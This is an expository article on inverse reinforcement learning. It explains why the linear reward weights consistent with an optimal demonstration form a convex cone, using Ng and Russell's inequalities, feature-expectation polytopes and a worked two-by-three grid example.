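# The cone of linear reward weights consistent with optimal demonstrations

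## What are reward weights, feature expectations and optimal demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of observing an agent, such as a driver, pilot or robot, and inferring the reward function behind its choices. A reward function assigns each situation a number for how good it is. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, such as speed or distance from the kerb, so only the weights have to be inferred. Even faultless behaviour narrows the weights only to a convex cone, which always includes the all-zero weights that give zero reward everywhere.

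The problem in this form goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which characterised all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell found that this set is usually large and called the difficulty degeneracy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

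### Decision processes and optimal policies

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward function R, a rule for where the agent starts, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent collects the reward of its current state, picks an action and moves. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of the same reward now.

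A policy π is a complete plan, with an action (or a probability for each action) for every state. Its value is the discounted total of reward that the agent can expect by following it:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every starting state at once. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists compute such policies, and both fields start from Bellman's equation. For rewards on states it reads

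V\*(s) = R(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. The best value obtainable from s is the reward there plus the discounted best value of wherever the best action leads. The equation has exactly one solution V\*, and any action that reaches the maximum is an optimal action in s. Ties are possible, so there can be several optimal policies.

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the inverse problem as finding the reward that best explains an agent's policy or a set of its recorded trajectories, given a decision process with the reward removed. Its example is a car joining a busy motorway, which has to model what the driver already in the lane wants. A recorded trajectory, or demonstration,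 is a sequence of states and the actions the agent took in them. A demonstration is optimal if every action in it is optimal under the agent's own reward. People are rarely so consistent, but assuming optimality is a useful starting point because any ambiguity that remains cannot be due to the demonstrator's mistakes.

Some ambiguity always remains because, as Arora and Doshi point out, a reward of zero in every state is consistent with any observed behavior. Under that reward, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal.

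### Rewards as weighted sums

To say anything more precise, the observer needs some structure in the reward. Suppose that a list of k numbers, the feature vector φ(s), describes each state, and that the reward is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The vector w holds the reward weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving to motivate this linear form. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, a mild preference for the middle lane and many other considerations. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights. They could list the considerations, and the linear form requires only that list.

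Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption of linear rewards unrestrictive, since the features themselves can be any nonlinear function of the state. This is mathematically correct, but the chosen features may still leave out something the demonstrator cares about. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the policy their algorithm finds falls short of the expert's by at most an amount proportional to the largest gap between the true reward and the weighted sum. Linear rewards also have practical advantages. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, choose them partly because people can read the weights, and partly because the geometry they rely on makes sense only in the linear case.

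Abbeel and Ng's formulation rests on a short calculation. Put the linear reward into the definition of value, then take the constant vector w outside the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. It depends on the policy and the environment, but not on preferences, which only the weights w represent. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value under every choice of weights, even if they behave differently step by step.

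One way to compute μ(π) is to measure how often the policy visits each state, discounting later visits, then multiply each state's discounted frequency by its features and sum the results. The discounted frequency of visits to each state-action pair is called the occupancy measure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure directly, scaled by 1 − γ so that the frequencies sum to one.

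### A grid with two weights

Brown and Niekum illustrate their work with a grid of two rows of three cells. The top-left cell is terminal, meaning the task ends there. The top-middle cell is grey, and the other five, including the terminal cell, are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds, except that a move into an outer wall leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9. Each colour has its own feature, so φ(s) is (1, 0) in a white cell and (0, 1) in the grey one. The reward weights are w = (w0, w1), where w0 is the reward for being in a white cell and w1 is the reward for being in the grey cell.

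The demonstrated policy is this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | white, terminal | grey: go left | white: go down |
| **Bottom** | white: go up | white: go left | white: go left |

From the top right, the agent could reach the terminal cell in two moves through the grey cell, but it takes four moves instead, going down, along the bottom row and up again.

The longer route passes through five white cells, counting both the start and the terminal cell. Its feature expectations are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.095 for white and 0 for grey, or (4.095, 0). The short cut passes through a white cell, a grey cell and then the white terminal cell, which gives (1 + 0.81, 0.9) = (1.81, 0.9). Under a third policy, the agent pushes against the top wall for ever, so it stays in the top-right cell and collects white at every step. The white total is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81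 + … = 10, which gives (10, 0).

These totals count the terminal cell's reward once, on arrival, as Brown and Niekum do when they compare the two routes. If the agent instead kept collecting the white reward in the terminal cell forever, every path that avoids grey would total 10w0, regardless of its length.

Any choice of weights now ranks the three policies by a single multiplication:

| Weights (w0, w1) | Walk round | Cut through | Stay put | Best |
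|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | −4.10 | −4.51 | −10 | walk round |
| (−1, −2) | −4.10 | −3.61 | −10 | cut through |
| (1, −3) | 4.10 | −0.89 | 10 | stay put |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tie |

In the second row, perhaps surprisingly, the agent still cuts through the grey cells even though their penalty is twice that of white cells, because the detour would add penalties for the extra white cells. The third row shows that the sign of w0 matters by itself, because an agent that receives positive reward for white cells has no reason to finish.

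### Half-spaces, cones and polytopes

Each pair of weights can be plotted as a point, with w0 on the horizontal axis and w1 on the vertical axis, so the all-zero reward is the origin. A straight line through the origin and all the points on one side of it form a half-space (in two dimensions, a half-plane). This is the set of w with a·w ≥ 0, where the vector a is perpendicular to the line and points into that side. The definition in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization* also allows lines that miss the origin, but comparisons between policies never produce one. Policy π is at least as good as π′ exactly when w·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0, and this inequality has no constant term, so its boundary always passes through the origin.

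If we draw a second line through the origin and again keep one side, the part of the sheet that survives both cuts is usually a wedge that starts at the origin and extends forever. The wedge is a cone, which means it contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. It is also convex, which *Unconstrained convex optimization* (Davenport and Romberg, 2026) explains as meaning that a straight path between any two points of the set stays inside it. Half-spaces are convex, and the overlap of convex sets is convex, so further cuts can make the wedge thinner but cannot dent it or split it. With more than two weights, the lines become planes and the wedge becomes something like an endless pyramid.

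A polytope is a bounded shape with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. On a second sheet of paper, each policy can be plotted as a point, with its white total on the horizontal axis and its grey total on the vertical axis. A rubber band stretched around the three policies at (4.095, 0), (1.81, 0.9) and (10, 0) encloses a triangle. By Abbeel and Ng's account of mixing policies, every point in the triangle gives the feature expectations of some random choice among the three. For example, if the agent tosses a fair coin once at the start, then walks round on heads and cuts through on tails, its feature expectations are the average of the first two points, (2.95, 0.45), halfway along one side of the triangle. With every possible policy included, the band encloses the feature-expectation polytope, whose corners determine the shape of the wedge on the first sheet.

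### The question, and why it matters

Suppose an observer knows the grid, the colours and the demonstrated policy, but not the weights. The observer wants to find which pairs (w0, w1) make that policy optimal, and how large the set of such pairs is. The table shows that (−1, −3) and (0, 0) belong to the set and that two other pairs do not. Doubling both weights doubles every value and changes no ranking, so (−2, −6) fits exactly as well as (−1, −3). Shi and Knox treat weights as directions for this reason. In the grid a direction is a single angle, so the size of the set is the angle of the wedge.

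The answer may hardly matter to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the expert's feature expectations to find a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but it isn't guaranteed to recover the true weights. The answer matters more to someone who wants to know what a person prefers, usually to predict or serve that person in circumstances nobody has yet observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation in the rate to learn from. Economists estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and used the estimates to predict what buyers would do under lower ones. Google Maps fitted a model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips and then used it to recommend routes.

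Predictions of this kind depend on which of the fitting rewards the observer picks. Two people with weights (−1, −3) and (−1, −10) both follow the demonstrated policy in every cell of the grid, so watching them there can't tell them apart. Blocking the bottom-middle cell and adding a third row of white cells underneath lengthens the route around the grey cell from five cells to seven. That route now gives each person a discounted reward of −5.22, while the route through the grey cell gives the first person −4.51 and the second −10.81. The first person therefore walks through the grey cell, while the second still goes around it.

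## Which inequalities must the weights satisfy?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows that, in a process with finitely many states, a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. These inequalities give a complete test for which weights fit, whereas testing candidate weights one pair at a time can never produce a full list. The derivation takes a few lines of matrix algebra and is easiest to follow with one free reward per state, before features are introduced.

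### Ng and Russell's theorem

Let P_π be the matrix whose row s lists the chances of each next state when the agent follows policy π from state s. Let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that takes action a everywhere. An agent in s collects the reward there and then the discounted value of wherever it lands. With the values and rewards of all states stacked into vectors V and R, this reads

V = R + γP_πV.

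Moving the V terms to the left gives (I − γP_π)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R.

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s. In the grid, the demonstrated policy's row for the top-right cell has 1 for that cell, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for the bottom row from right to left, 0.6561 for the terminal cell and 0 for the grey cell.

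Now suppose that the agent deviates once. In state s it takes some other action a, and from the next step on it returns to π. The deviation earns R(s) + γ(P_aV)(s), while staying with π earns R(s) + γ(P_πV)(s). As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides on the proof, R(s) is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it drops out of the comparison. The deviation brings no gain exactly when (P_πV)(s) ≥ (P_aV)(s). Requiring this in every state, and substituting the formula for V, gives Ng and Russell's condition:

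(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The left-hand side is a vector with one entry per state, and every entry must be at least zero. The matrix multiplying R depends only on the environment and the policy, both of which the observer knows, so each row is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards.

### Why one-step changes suffice

If one of the inequalities fails, π is not optimal, because changing a single action earns more reward. It is less obvious that π is optimal whenever all the inequalities hold, because another policy may differ from π in every state, and changes that each lose reward alone might gain reward together.

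Induction rules this out. Suppose all the inequalities hold, and let π′ be any other policy. Following π′ for one step and then π earns no more than following π throughout. Following π′ for two steps before switching to π earns no more than following it for one, because the second step is itself a one-step deviation from π, starting from the state the agent has reached. The same argument extends to any number of steps n. Rewards after step n carry a factor of γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so following π′ forever cannot beat π either.

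The same result follows from Bellman's equation. When no one-step change helps, π's action reaches the maximum in every state, so V solves the equation. *API Survey*, an overview of methods that alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, notes that the right-hand side of the equation is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different value functions brings them closer together. Applying it to a solution leaves that solution unchanged, so there cannot be two distinct solutions, and V must be the optimal value function V\*.

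If a one-step change helps, the agent can adopt it permanently. By the policy improvement theorem, choosing the best one-step action in every state produces a policy at least as good as the old one everywhere. HTW Dresden's *Bellman Equations and Optimal Policies* proves the theorem, but without discounting (γ = 1) the proof requires that both the old and the new policy be certain to reach the end state in finitely many steps. With γ below 1, it needs no such condition because distant rewards are discounted toward zero.

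In the grid, under the weights (1, −3), an agent in the top-right cell earns 4.10 by walking round, as demonstrated, and 10 by pushing against the wall for ever. Pushing once and then walking round earns 1 + 0.9 × 4.10 = 4.69, which is also more than 4.10. The observer can therefore tell that the demonstrated policy is suboptimal without considering pushing for ever.

Under the theorem, the weights must satisfy one inequality for each state and each action that the policy π does not take there, or |S|(|A| − 1) in total for |S| states and |A| actions. Comparing π with every deterministic policy can take up to |A|^|S| comparisons. In the grid, the agent chooses among four actions in each of five cells, so 15 inequalities replace a comparison with 4⁵ = 1,024 policies.

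### From rewards to weights

Let Φ be the matrix whose row s is the feature vector φ(s). Linear rewards are then R = Φw, and the condition becomes (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹Φw ≥ 0. The unknowns are the k weights, regardless of the number of states.

This version has a more readable equivalent. Write μ^(s,a) for the expected discounted feature totals of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. If a is the action that π takes in s, and b is any other action, the condition is

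w·(μ^(s,a) − μ^(s,b)) ≥ 0.

The two forms agree because both totals begin with φ(s), which cancels in the subtraction and leaves γ times the matching row of the matrix version. Brown and Niekum state the theorem in this second form, which makes it clear that each inequality defines a half-space. The vector perpendicular to the half-space's boundary is a difference between two feature totals, and the observer can compute it without knowing anything about the agent's preferences.

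Because the inequalities have no constant term, the sum of two solutions w and w′ is also a solution, as adding the two versions of each inequality shows. Multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, because it scales the left-hand sides without changing their signs. The all-zero weights always satisfy the inequalities, since each becomes 0 ≥ 0, but they give the agent no reason to prefer the demonstrated behaviour to any other. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses this lack of a constant term, called homogeneity, to conclude that its set of feasible weights is a cone. It then keeps only the weight vectors of length at most one, so with two features the set becomes a wedge of the unit disk.

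In the grid, the weights (−1, −3) and (−1, −10) both fit the demonstrated route, so their sum (−2, −13) must fit it too. If two people with these weights take the same route, a third person whose likes and dislikes are the sum of theirs would also take it.

### Fifteen inequalities in the grid, two that matter

To write out the grid's inequalities, the observer first needs the feature totals that the policy collects starting from each cell. The observer computes these backwards from the terminal cell, whose total is (1, 0). Every other cell's total is its own features plus 0.9 times the total of the cell that the policy moves to next. For example, the bottom-left cell has 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 white, and the bottom-middle cell has 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71.

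Each alternative move then gives one inequality, after division by the common factor of 0.9:

| Cell | Totals under the policy (white, grey) | Inequalities from the other three moves |
|---|---|---|
| Top middle (grey) | (0.9, 1) | up: 0.1w0 ≥ w1; right and down: w0 ≤ 0 |
| Top right | (4.095, 0) | left: 2.539w0 ≥ w1; up and right: w0 ≤ 0 |
| Bottom left | (1.9, 0) | left, right and down: w0 ≤ 0 |
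| Bottom middle | (2.71, 0) | up: w0 ≥ w1; right and down: w0 ≤ 0 |
| Bottom right | (3.439, 0) | up, right and down: w0 ≤ 0 |

Twelve of the fifteen inequalities reduce to w0 ≤ 0. In each, the alternative move wastes time because the agent either bumps into a wall or walks away from the terminal cell. The delay adds white cells to the total and changes nothing else, so the policy is optimal only if white cells have zero or negative reward.

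The inequality for moving left from the top-right cell compares the detour with the short cut. Written out as whole routes, it says

w0 + γw0 + γ²w0 + γ³w0 + γ⁴w0 ≥ w0 + γw1 + γ²w0.

Subtracting w0 + γ²w0 from both sides and dividing by γ leaves (1 + γ² + γ³)w0 ≥ w1, which for γ = 0.9 is 2.539w0 ≥ w1. If each white cell has a reward of −1, the grey cell's reward must be −2.539 or lower for the detour to be optimal, so the weights (−1, −3) fit the demonstrated policy but (−1, −2) do not.

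The remaining two inequalities, w1 ≤ w0 from the bottom-middle cell and w1 ≤ 0.1w0 from the grey cell, are redundant. When w0 ≤ 0, we have 2.539w0 ≤ w0 ≤ 0.1w0, so any w1 that satisfies w1 ≤ 2.539w0 also satisfies the other two. In the grid, an agent that goes two moves out of its way to avoid grey will also avoid it from the bottom-middle cell, where the white route to the end is just as short.

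The solution set is thus

w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0,

and neither inequality can go. Without w0 ≤ 0 the weights (1, −3) would get in, and without the other (−1, −2) would. Brown and Niekum automate this check for larger problems. They scale the inequalities to a common length and delete duplicates. Then they drop each remaining one in turn and use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, to see whether the others still enforce it. If they do, the inequality is redundant.

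The result depends heavily on how the task ends. If the agent keeps collecting white in the terminal cell for ever, every route avoiding grey is worth 10w0. The twelve inequalities about wasted time then all become 0 ≥ 0, and the three involving grey become w1 ≤ w0. The wedge becomes a half-plane, which now includes weights such as (1, −3).

Equal weights such as (1, 1) also fit in the never-ending version, since a constant reward makes every policy equally good. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, list constant rewards among the trivial solutions that the inequalities always admit. This is true for the processes they study, which never end. When a task can end, a positive constant reward favors delaying the end, and a negative one favors reaching it sooner. In the original grid, equal positive weights violate w0 ≤ 0, and equal negative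 weights make it optimal to go through the grey cell.

### Optimal from every state or only from the start?

Ng and Russell's inequalities cover every state, including those that the agent never enters. Much of the literature uses a weaker condition, under which a policy is optimal if it earns the highest expected total reward from wherever the agent starts. The two conditions can yield different cones, and papers often use the word "optimal" for both.

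Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) define both sets in *Offline Inverse RL*. Optimality from every state is the stricter requirement, so its cone lies inside the cone for optimality from the start.

Suppose the agent in the grid always starts in the bottom-left cell, moves up and finishes, collecting (1.9, 0). Every other plan collects at least as much white, because the only cells within one move of the start are white, and no plan collects less than zero grey. If neither weight is positive, no plan beats moving up. If w0 is positive, staying put forever is better, and if w1 is positive, walking to the grey cell and staying there is better. The cone for this start is therefore w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0, a quarter of the plane. It includes (−1, −2), under which the demonstrated policy is suboptimal in the top-right cell.

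Keeping only the visited cells' inequalities from the fifteen does not give this larger cone. The bottom-left cell on its own gives just w0 ≤ 0, which admits (−1, 5), but an agent with those weights would head straight for the grey cell. The one-step test misses this because it assumes that after one move to the right the agent returns to the demonstrated policy and never reaches grey. One-step checks are sufficient only when they cover every state. Lazzati and colleagues prove the correct condition for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In each visited state, the expert's action must do at least as well as every alternative, whatever the agent does in states the expert never visits.

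The cones coincide if the expert has some chance of visiting every state. A policy that is optimal from the start must also be optimal from every state it reaches, because otherwise the agent could switch to a better plan on arrival and raise its total from the start. Stachurski, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, prove this for very general state spaces. They also show that optimality from a single state implies optimality from every state when the policy mixes thoroughly, which in a finite process means that it can eventually lead from any state to any other. The grid's policy does not mix in this way because it ends in the terminal cell and stays there, but the cones are still equal if the start gives each of the five other cells some probability.

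Visiting every state is sufficient for both kinds of optimality to give the same cone, but it isn't necessary. An agent that starts in the top-right cell and follows the demonstrated policy never enters the grey cell. From that start, comparing the walk round with the short cut still gives 2.539w0 ≥ w1, and comparing the walk with staying put gives w0 ≤ 0. These are the same two inequalities as before, so the cone is the same.

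The choice of condition depends partly on the data and partly on how the demonstrator was trained. An observer who has only recordings of the expert cannot know what it would do in states it never visited, so Lazzati and colleagues use the start-based set. Kim and colleagues use it too, and they require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which fixes the scale and excludes the zero reward. Stachurski and colleagues point out that many modern algorithms maximise an average over starting states, and that even a policy that maximises this average perfectly need not be optimal in every state. For a demonstrator trained this way, inequalities for every state would be stricter than the training objective.

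Lazzati and colleagues regard differences in unvisited states as irrelevant, since a new agent trained on the inferred reward will not visit those states either. That holds as long as the new agent starts where the expert did. An observer who has watched only from the bottom-left cell may infer the weights (−1, −2), and will then predict that a person placed in the top-right cell crosses the grey, whereas the demonstrated policy goes round it.

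### Continuous spaces

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so its states can't be listed one per row in a matrix. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) extended the result to such problems in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*. They use costs, which the agent minimises, and define optimality from a start distribution. They assume that states and actions lie in bounded regions that include their boundaries, and that a small change in either changes the costs and the probabilities of the next state at most proportionally.

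Their condition uses a function u that assigns a number to every state and acts as a candidate for the lowest achievable cost from there. For each state x and action a, the quantity

c(x, a) + γE[u(next state)] − u(x)

measures how much the agent loses by taking a in x. A cost function c is compatible with the expert exactly when some u makes this loss non-negative everywhere and zero, on average, along the expert's own path. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that the compatible cost functions again form a convex cone. The cone is also closed, meaning that a sequence of compatible costs can never converge to an incompatible one. With finitely many states, all of which the expert visits, the condition reduces to Ng and Russell's inequalities with the sign reversed.

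For finite problems the same idea gives a recipe for constructing rewards as well as testing them. The recipe applies when the reward may depend on the action as well as the state and the expert visits every state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses it to write the whole set explicitly. Choose any number V(s) for each state and any penalty of zero or more for each action that the expert does not take. Then set

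r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − penalty(s, a),

with no penalty on the expert's own actions. Every compatible reward has this form, and every reward of this form is compatible. Setting all the V(s) to zero and all the penalties to 1 gives a simple example that Lazzati and colleagues mention, a reward of 0 for doing what the expert did and −1 for anything else. A reward on states alone cannot usually take that shape, because it can't treat two actions in the same state differently.

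A continuous problem has infinitely many inequalities, one for each state-action pair, and a computer can impose only some of them. Kamoutsi and colleagues impose the inequalities for a random sample of pairs. They test this method on a one-dimensional system with random disturbances, where the cost is a weighted sum of nine known functions, such as x², a² and xa. The number of samples needed for their guarantee grows exponentially with the combined dimension of states and actions, so the method suits small and medium-sized problems.

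### Solving the inequalities today

Ng and Russell's inequalities are still used, although Zhu and colleagues note that practitioners often avoid them because Ng and Russell did not describe how to implement a solver. Zhu and colleagues rewrite the problem so that it can be entered almost line by line into CVXPY, a Python package for convex optimisation. The allowed rewards are those that satisfy the inequalities and stay within a limit on the size of each reward. Among these, the solver maximises the expert's action's advantage over the next-best action, summed over all states, minus a penalty for large or numerous non-zero rewards. The inequalities are linear and the optimisation problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

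Zhu and colleagues tried this on a 16-by-16 grid with five actions, where one move in ten went in a random direction. The method used 1,024 inequalities instead of comparing the expert's policy with 5²⁵⁶ policies, a number with 179 digits. Solving them took 1.65 seconds. The recovered rewards had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true ones, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The optimal policy computed from the recovered rewards matched the expert's in 94% of states. Any reward that satisfies the inequalities makes the expert's policy optimal, so the mismatches in the other 6% must come from ties between actions or numerical rounding.

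The objective matters because the inequalities alone do not exclude the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues show that if the penalty on non-zero rewards exceeds a threshold they derive, the program's optimal solution is zero. Kamoutsi and colleagues prevent this by adding an equation that sets the total loss over all states and actions to 1. Under a constant cost function every action has zero loss, so the equation excludes all constant cost functions, including zero. With some choices of features, however, only the zero reward satisfies the inequalities, and Ng and Russell relaxed the inequalities for that case.

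## Why is the set a cone, and what decides how wide it is?

Ng and Russell's inequalities let an observer compute the weights that fit a policy, but they don't explain why those weights fill a thin wedge for one policy and more than a third of the plane for another. The reason becomes clear when each policy is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its feature expectations. The fitting weights depend only on where the demonstrated policy's point lies in the feature-expectation polytope and how sharply the boundary bends there.

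### Why the achievable totals form a polytope

The occupancy measure gives a discounted frequency d(s, a) for each state s and action a. No frequency can be negative, and the agent's discounted visits to a state must equal its chance of starting there plus its discounted arrivals.

Σₐ d(s, a) = start(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

The sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses these conditions to describe the whole set of occupancy measures. A list of numbers satisfies them exactly when it is the occupancy measure of some policy. There are finitely many conditions, all linear, and the frequencies add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so the set is a polytope.

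A policy can be recovered from its frequencies by dividing each d(s, a) by the total for state s. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this step to turn the best occupancy measure into the best policy. It also shows why an ordinary randomised policy can do anything that an agent can do by tossing coins at the start. Suppose the agent in the top-right cell of the grid tosses a fair coin once, then stays put for ever on heads and walks round on tails. Its average discounted frequency is 5 for pushing against the wall and 0.5 for stepping down. An agent without a coin can match this by pushing with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, every time it is in that cell. Both agents collect 7.05 white on average.

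*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the corners of the occupancy polytope correspond exactly to the deterministic policies. Each corner is the only optimal point for some reward, and every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so each corner must belong to a deterministic policy. Conversely, a deterministic policy's point cannot be a mixture of two different points. The policies behind those two points could take only actions that the deterministic policy takes, so they would take the same action in every state they visit and their points would be the same.

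*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) adds that the polytope lies in a flat space of dimension |S|(|A| − 1), because each state's balance equation removes one dimension. With two states and two actions, there are four frequencies and two balance equations, so the polytope is two-dimensional. The grid has five cells with four actions each, so its 20 frequencies and five balance equations leave 15 dimensions.

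Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they also form a polytope, because a linear map always turns a polytope into another polytope. With two features, the map flattens the grid's 15-dimensional polytope onto a plane. Every corner of the flattened figure comes from a corner of the original, but many original corners land on an edge of the figure or inside it.

### The grid's polygon

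From the top-right start, the grid's 1,024 deterministic policies produce only 12 different pairs of white and grey totals. Many policies differ only in cells the agent never reaches, and others waste time in different white cells but end with the same totals. Three of the four corners are familiar: staying put at (10, 0), cutting through at (1.81, 0.9) and the demonstrated walk round at (4.095, 0). The fourth, at (1, 9), comes from stepping left into the grey cell and pushing against the top wall for ever, which gives 1 white and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 grey.

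The other eight points lie on the long edge between (10, 0) and (1, 9) or inside the polygon. If a policy never reaches the terminal cell, its totals add up to 10, so its point lies on that edge. For example, an agent that alternates forever between the top-right cell and the grey one collects (5.26, 4.74).

### The normal cone

Picture the weights w as an arrow on the sheet with the polygon. Draw a line at right angles to the arrow and slide it across the polygon in the arrow's direction. All points on the line have the same value w·μ, and the value rises as the line advances, so the last point it touches is the best policy. The weights make the demonstrated point μ_E optimal exactly when the line leaves the polygon there, or in symbols when

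w·(μ_E − μ) ≥ 0 for every μ in the polytope.

The weights w that satisfy this condition form the normal cone of the polytope at μ_E. This is the same set as the policy cone, which contains all the weights under which the demonstrated policy is optimal from the start. Kim and colleagues state this identity for rewards on state-action pairs. They also require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which restricts the weights to a flat slice of the cone.

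The previous section derived the cone shape from the missing constant term, and the picture shows it too. Lengthening an arrow does not turn its line, so μ_E is still best for the longer arrow. If μ_E is best for two arrows, it is also best for their sum.

The condition covers infinitely many points μ, but only the corners need checking, because a mixture of policies cannot be better than the best policy in it. Of the corners, only the neighbours of μ_E matter. Any move from μ_E to another point of the polytope is a nonnegative combination of moves along the edges that leave μ_E, so it cannot increase the return unless one of those edges does. The demonstrated corner (4.095, 0) has the neighbours (10, 0) and (1.81, 0.9), which is why only two of the fifteen inequalities remained. When Brown and Niekum delete redundant inequalities by linear programming, they find the edges that leave the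 demonstrated corner without drawing the polytope.

### Corners, edges and interior points

If the demonstrated policy's feature expectations are at a corner of the set of achievable feature expectations, some weight vector gives it a strictly higher return than the policies at every other corner. Because the margin is positive, the policy stays optimal when the weights change slightly. With k weights, the cone therefore has full dimension k.

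A point partway along an edge has a much thinner cone. Suppose a person tosses a coin each time they reach the top-right cell and cuts through on heads, so the average totals are (2.95, 0.45). The sliding line can leave the polygon at that point only if it lies flat against the whole edge, so the only fitting weights are multiples of (−1, −2.539). An observer who is sure that this person is optimal can therefore work out exactly how many white cells one grey cell is worth. No amount of watching someone who always walks round would reveal this. With k features, a point in the middle of a j-dimensional face has a cone of dimension k − j.

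From a point inside the polygon, it is possible to move in every direction, so under any non-zero weights some other point scores higher. Even a deterministic policy can land inside the polygon. An agent that goes down, left, up into the grey cell and left to the end collects (3.37, 0.73), and only zero weights make this route optimal. If grey is bad enough to justify the detour, the agent should stay on white from the bottom-middle cell, because the white route to the end is just as short from there. Otherwise, it should have cut through grey at once.

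If the polytope has full dimension, a point in its interior is optimal only when all the weights are zero. In the grid, the polygon shrinks to a segment from (10, 0) to (1, 9) if the agent keeps collecting white in the terminal cell forever, because every policy's totals then add up to 10. Cutting through now gives (9.1, 0.9), which lies between the endpoints. Its cone is the whole line w0 = w1, because those weights make all policies equally good. The demonstrated policy is at the endpoint (10, 0), where the cone is the half-plane w1 ≤ w0.

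If the boundary had no corners, each boundary point would have a single outward direction, and an optimal demonstration would fix the weights except for their scale. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) assumes a smooth boundary in its proofs. But its model has finitely many states and actions, so the achievable set is a polytope, which has corners.

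The difference affects one of their results. They consider a learner who cannot see some of what the teacher cares about, and prove that the teacher's optimal policy then looks suboptimal to the learner under every non-zero reward the learner could express. The grid is a counterexample. A teacher with weights (1, −3) stays put and collects (10, 0). A learner who sees only the white total sees the highest possible value, 10, so the policy is optimal for any positive weight on white. With a smooth boundary, the teacher would have given up a little white to avoid a little grey, and the learner would have seen a white total below the maximum.

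### The cones of all policies fill the plane

Every arrow has a best corner, so the cones of the four corners together cover the whole plane. They overlap only along their edges, where two corners tie. Geometers call such a collection of cones a normal fan.

| Policy from the top right | Totals | Angle of the corner | Weights that make it optimal | Angle of the cone | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
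| Stay put | (10, 0) | 45° | w0 ≥ 0 and w1 ≤ w0 | 135° | 37.5% |
| Stay in the grey cell | (1, 9) | 39.3° | w1 ≥ w0 and w1 ≥ 0.1w0 | 140.7° | 39.1% |
| Cut through | (1.81, 0.9) | 117.2° | 2.539w0 ≤ w1 ≤ 0.1w0 | 62.8° | 17.4% |
| Walk round (demonstrated) | (4.095, 0) | 158.5° | w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539w0 | 21.5° | 6.0% |

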